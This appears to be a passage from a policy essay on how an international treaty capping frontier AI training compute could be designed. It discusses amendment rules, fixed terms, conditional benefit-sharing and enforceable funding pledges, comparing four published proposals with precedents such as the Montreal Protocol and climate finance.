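A closed list of functions is the most direct protection against a wider mandate. The founding text could state that the inspectorate may only count chips, check training runs and report violations. Courts have sometimes enforced such limits. In 1996 the International Court of Justice refused to answer the World Health Organization's question about the legality of nuclear weapons, because the subject lay outside the functions in the organisation's constitution. The UN General Assembly had asked nearly the same question and received an answer the same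 day, so the limit on the WHO's functions did not stop another body from taking up the subject.

A closed list of functions needs an amendment rule that makes it hard to add functions but easy to adjust the compute cap. The Montreal Protocol separates similar decisions. Members can tighten limits on a chemical the treaty already covers if two-thirds vote in favour, including majorities of both developed and developing countries, and the change binds all members. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. A compute treaty could similarly let members lower the cap by vote but require ratification before the inspectorate took on labour or bias issues.

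Scher and colleagues chose a different rule, under which an American-Chinese council can amend any part of the agreement by consensus and other members can only make recommendations. This makes it hard for a majority to add the subjects it favours. It would not stop the United States and China from widening the mandate together, and a government deciding whether to join might worry about that more than about drift.

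A demanding amendment rule can also block changes that the core task needs. If developers learned to build dangerous systems with very few chips, the inspectorate might need to monitor research or the use of existing models. A parliament that disliked the treaty could delay the amendment allowing this, and other governments could ask for new concessions in return for ratifying it.

Fixed terms are another way to correct mistakes. Finke considers a limit on AI that expires unless members vote to extend it. The expiry date is clear and governments are familiar with the arrangement. However, developers who expected the limit to lapse could prepare for a burst of training, and lobbyists would know when to press for its end. He recommends a fixed initial period to let a new organisation work out when AI development could safely resume.

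Sponsors could apply the term only to the benefits. A capacity programme might end after five years unless its members renewed it, while the inspectorate continued. This would prevent a useless programme from continuing indefinitely, but the recipients would have accepted a permanent limit in return for temporary benefits. They could ask for a right to leave if the programme ended. Finke suggests four months' notice for withdrawal, so that members could respond if an outsider started to catch up. Scher and colleagues want twelve months, during which the departing state would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters, and few governments would consider that a real exit.

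### Making benefits depend on compliance

The ozone fund pays large grants in instalments and checks that the country has met its targets before releasing the next one. An AI fund could do the same without much change to the inspectorate's job. Inspectors would certify that a country respected the cap, and the fund's board would decide whether to pay.

Some benefits are easier to withdraw than others. A company can cut off access to a model that runs on its own servers, but a government that receives chips can keep them after breaking the agreement. O'Keefe (2024) warns in *Chips for Peace* that a state might leave with shared chips or model weights (the learned values that make a model work) and so weaken the agreement. He thinks benefits must help recipients without undermining the agreement if those recipients defect. But recipients usually want benefits that donors cannot take back. A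 health ministry whose clinics depend on a hosted American model, for example, has to worry that the US government will switch it off during an unrelated dispute.

Donors may also hesitate to enforce such conditions, since cutting off a medical model would hurt patients who had nothing to do with a secret training run.

### What four AI proposals would give other states

The proposals for a limit on frontier AI generally describe the restrictions in much more detail than the benefits.

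| Proposal | What states without frontier developers would receive | Who would administer it | Would the safety body's powers grow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe | Subsidised models, computing power to run them, local adaptation, training or cash | Unspecified, though leading states would pay | Not necessarily |
| Scher and colleagues | Permission to buy and use monitored AI chips | The agreement's technical body, under the American-Chinese council | Yes, because it would control access to chips |
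| Scholefield and colleagues | Nothing specific | Nobody | No |
| Villalobos and Maas | A share of AI's benefits and access to markets | Mostly left to later decisions | Possibly, by decision of the members' conference |

O'Keefe's plan is the most generous. The United States and its allies would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits and keep dangerous systems from non-members. A central organisation would set safety standards and inspect, but each government would write and enforce its own rules. A country that broke the standards could lose its membership and with it the supply of advanced chips and models. O'Keefe wants recipients to help design the whole package from the start, partly because some developing countries feel that the IAEA gave less assistance than it promised. The plan does not specify which organisation would distribute the benefits, so it could be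 the one that inspects or a separate one.

O'Keefe's proposal also depends on American leadership, and American officials have rejected global governance of AI since he published it in July 2024. Pax Silica does not require its members to adopt safety rules for frontier training. O'Keefe leaves open whether China could join the arrangement he proposes.

The draft by Scher and colleagues has no article on sharing benefits, although preserving access to them is an aim in the preamble. The incentive to join comes from the chip rules, under which sales between members would presumptively be approved and sales to outsiders presumptively denied. This offers little to a country that can already buy chips, but it could be a large concession to China. Chinese participants in Shanghai wanted relief from American export controls above all, and the draft would let China buy monitored chips on the same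 terms as other members. Chipmaking equipment would still need the consent of both the United States and China.

The technical body would have to approve every transfer, so it would administer the main benefit as well as the restriction. This role is easier to defend than having inspectors run a university programme, because inspectors need to know where chips go. Two other powers could draw the inspectors further into deciding who deserves what. The council could limit the world's annual production of AI chips, which would make every approval more valuable. The body's director could also exempt safe projects, such as medical systems, from the cap, and governments would surely lobby for these exemptions.

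Scholefield and colleagues propose the narrowest safety institutions and leave governments to enforce any pause. They call benefit-sharing and trade the most promising incentives, but their recommended treaty includes neither. The treaty also has no exemption for a joint international laboratory, whose models members might have shared.

Villalobos and Maas propose the widest scope, covering safety standards, joint research, emergencies and benefit-sharing. They hope one convention would prevent a split between an American-led safety agreement and a Chinese-led one that emphasises benefits. They would make some AI benefits and access to members' markets depend on compliance. Members could begin with a basic inspection system and let their conference develop it without a new protocol. That would save time, but the safety body's powers could then grow without new ratification.

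The evidence that such incentives work is weaker than it may appear. Scholefield and colleagues cite research by Steven Hoffman and others, who found that treaties about trade or finance were more effective than other treaties. A treaty about trade is different from a safety treaty that uses trade as a reward, so the finding supports these plans only indirectly.

### Whether governments keep promises outside the treaty

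The main objection to all of these designs is that governments can more easily break a promise made outside the treaty. If the cap is binding but the fund is only a pledge, a change of government or a bad budget could end the payments while the cap remained in force.

Climate finance is the obvious test. At Copenhagen in 2009, rich countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, counted $83.3 billion in 2020 and $89.6 billion in 2021. By its count, they met the target two years late, with $115.9 billion in 2022. Oxfam and other critics put the real value far lower, because much of the money came as loans that recipients have to repay.

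This supports the objection, but the pledge had weaknesses besides its legal status. No formula divided the $100 billion among the donors, so no government had clearly failed to pay its share. Governments had not agreed what counted as climate finance, and nothing happened to those that paid too little. The ozone fund divides its budget among donors using the scale for UN contributions and has rules on which costs it covers. Donors have paid more than nine-tenths of what they pledged to it.

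A promise inside a treaty can also fail, as the duty to finance the international seabed-mining company did in 1994. The Paris Agreement requires developed countries to provide climate finance but gives no amount. A precise promise with named payers may therefore be worth more than a vague treaty article, even if the promise is made outside the treaty.

Small sums are also easier to get through a parliament. The climate pledge was about 300 times as large as the ozone fund's current annual budget. The $3 billion that António Guterres wants for AI capacity is much closer to the ozone fund's budget. A promise to share the wealth from advanced AI would be closer in size to the climate pledge, or far larger.

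### Payment in advance, escrow and conditional entry

Recipients could ask for the money before they accept the cap. This moves the risk to the donors, because a government may take the money and then refuse inspectors. Governments can divide the risk by making the exchange in stages. Under a 1994 agreement, Russia sent Ukraine fuel for its nuclear power stations over the same ten months in which Ukraine sent back the first 200 nuclear warheads. The staged exchange protected Ukraine only while it still had warheads to hand over. Ukraine got the fuel, but Russia later broke its separate promise to respect Ukraine's borders.

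In escrow, a third party holds the money until both sides have done what they agreed to do. In January 1981 the United States moved about $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an account that Algeria's central bank held at the Bank of England. The Bank released the money after Algeria certified that 52 American hostages had left Iran. That exchange ended in a day, whereas a compute cap would last for years, so donors would have to refill the account. Money or cloud computing credit would also suit escrow better than chips, which are typically useful for only a few years.

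Sponsors could instead delay both treaties until the fund has its money. Governments did this with the International Fund for Agricultural Development, which lends to poor farmers. They opened its founding agreement for signature in December 1976, after pledges had reached $1 billion, and it took effect only when enough donors had formally committed their contributions. An AI treaty with this rule could not start with an empty fund. But one large donor could hold up the cap by withholding its share, while companies kept training larger models. The rule also guarantees only the first round of money.

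The ozone treaty offers a partial answer for later rounds. Its 1990 revision recognises that developing countries' ability to comply depends on receiving money and technology. A country that does not receive enough can notify the treaty's secretariat, and the other members cannot start non-compliance proceedings against it while they consider the case. Donors that stop paying therefore also put the protection of the ozone layer at risk.

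A compute treaty could copy this only in part. A country that used CFCs for another year did a small amount of extra damage, but a host state that suspended the cap for a year might allow the one training run the treaty was supposed to prevent. The treaty's sponsors could let a country that had not been paid postpone moving small clusters or filing reports, but postponing the cap would be unsafe.
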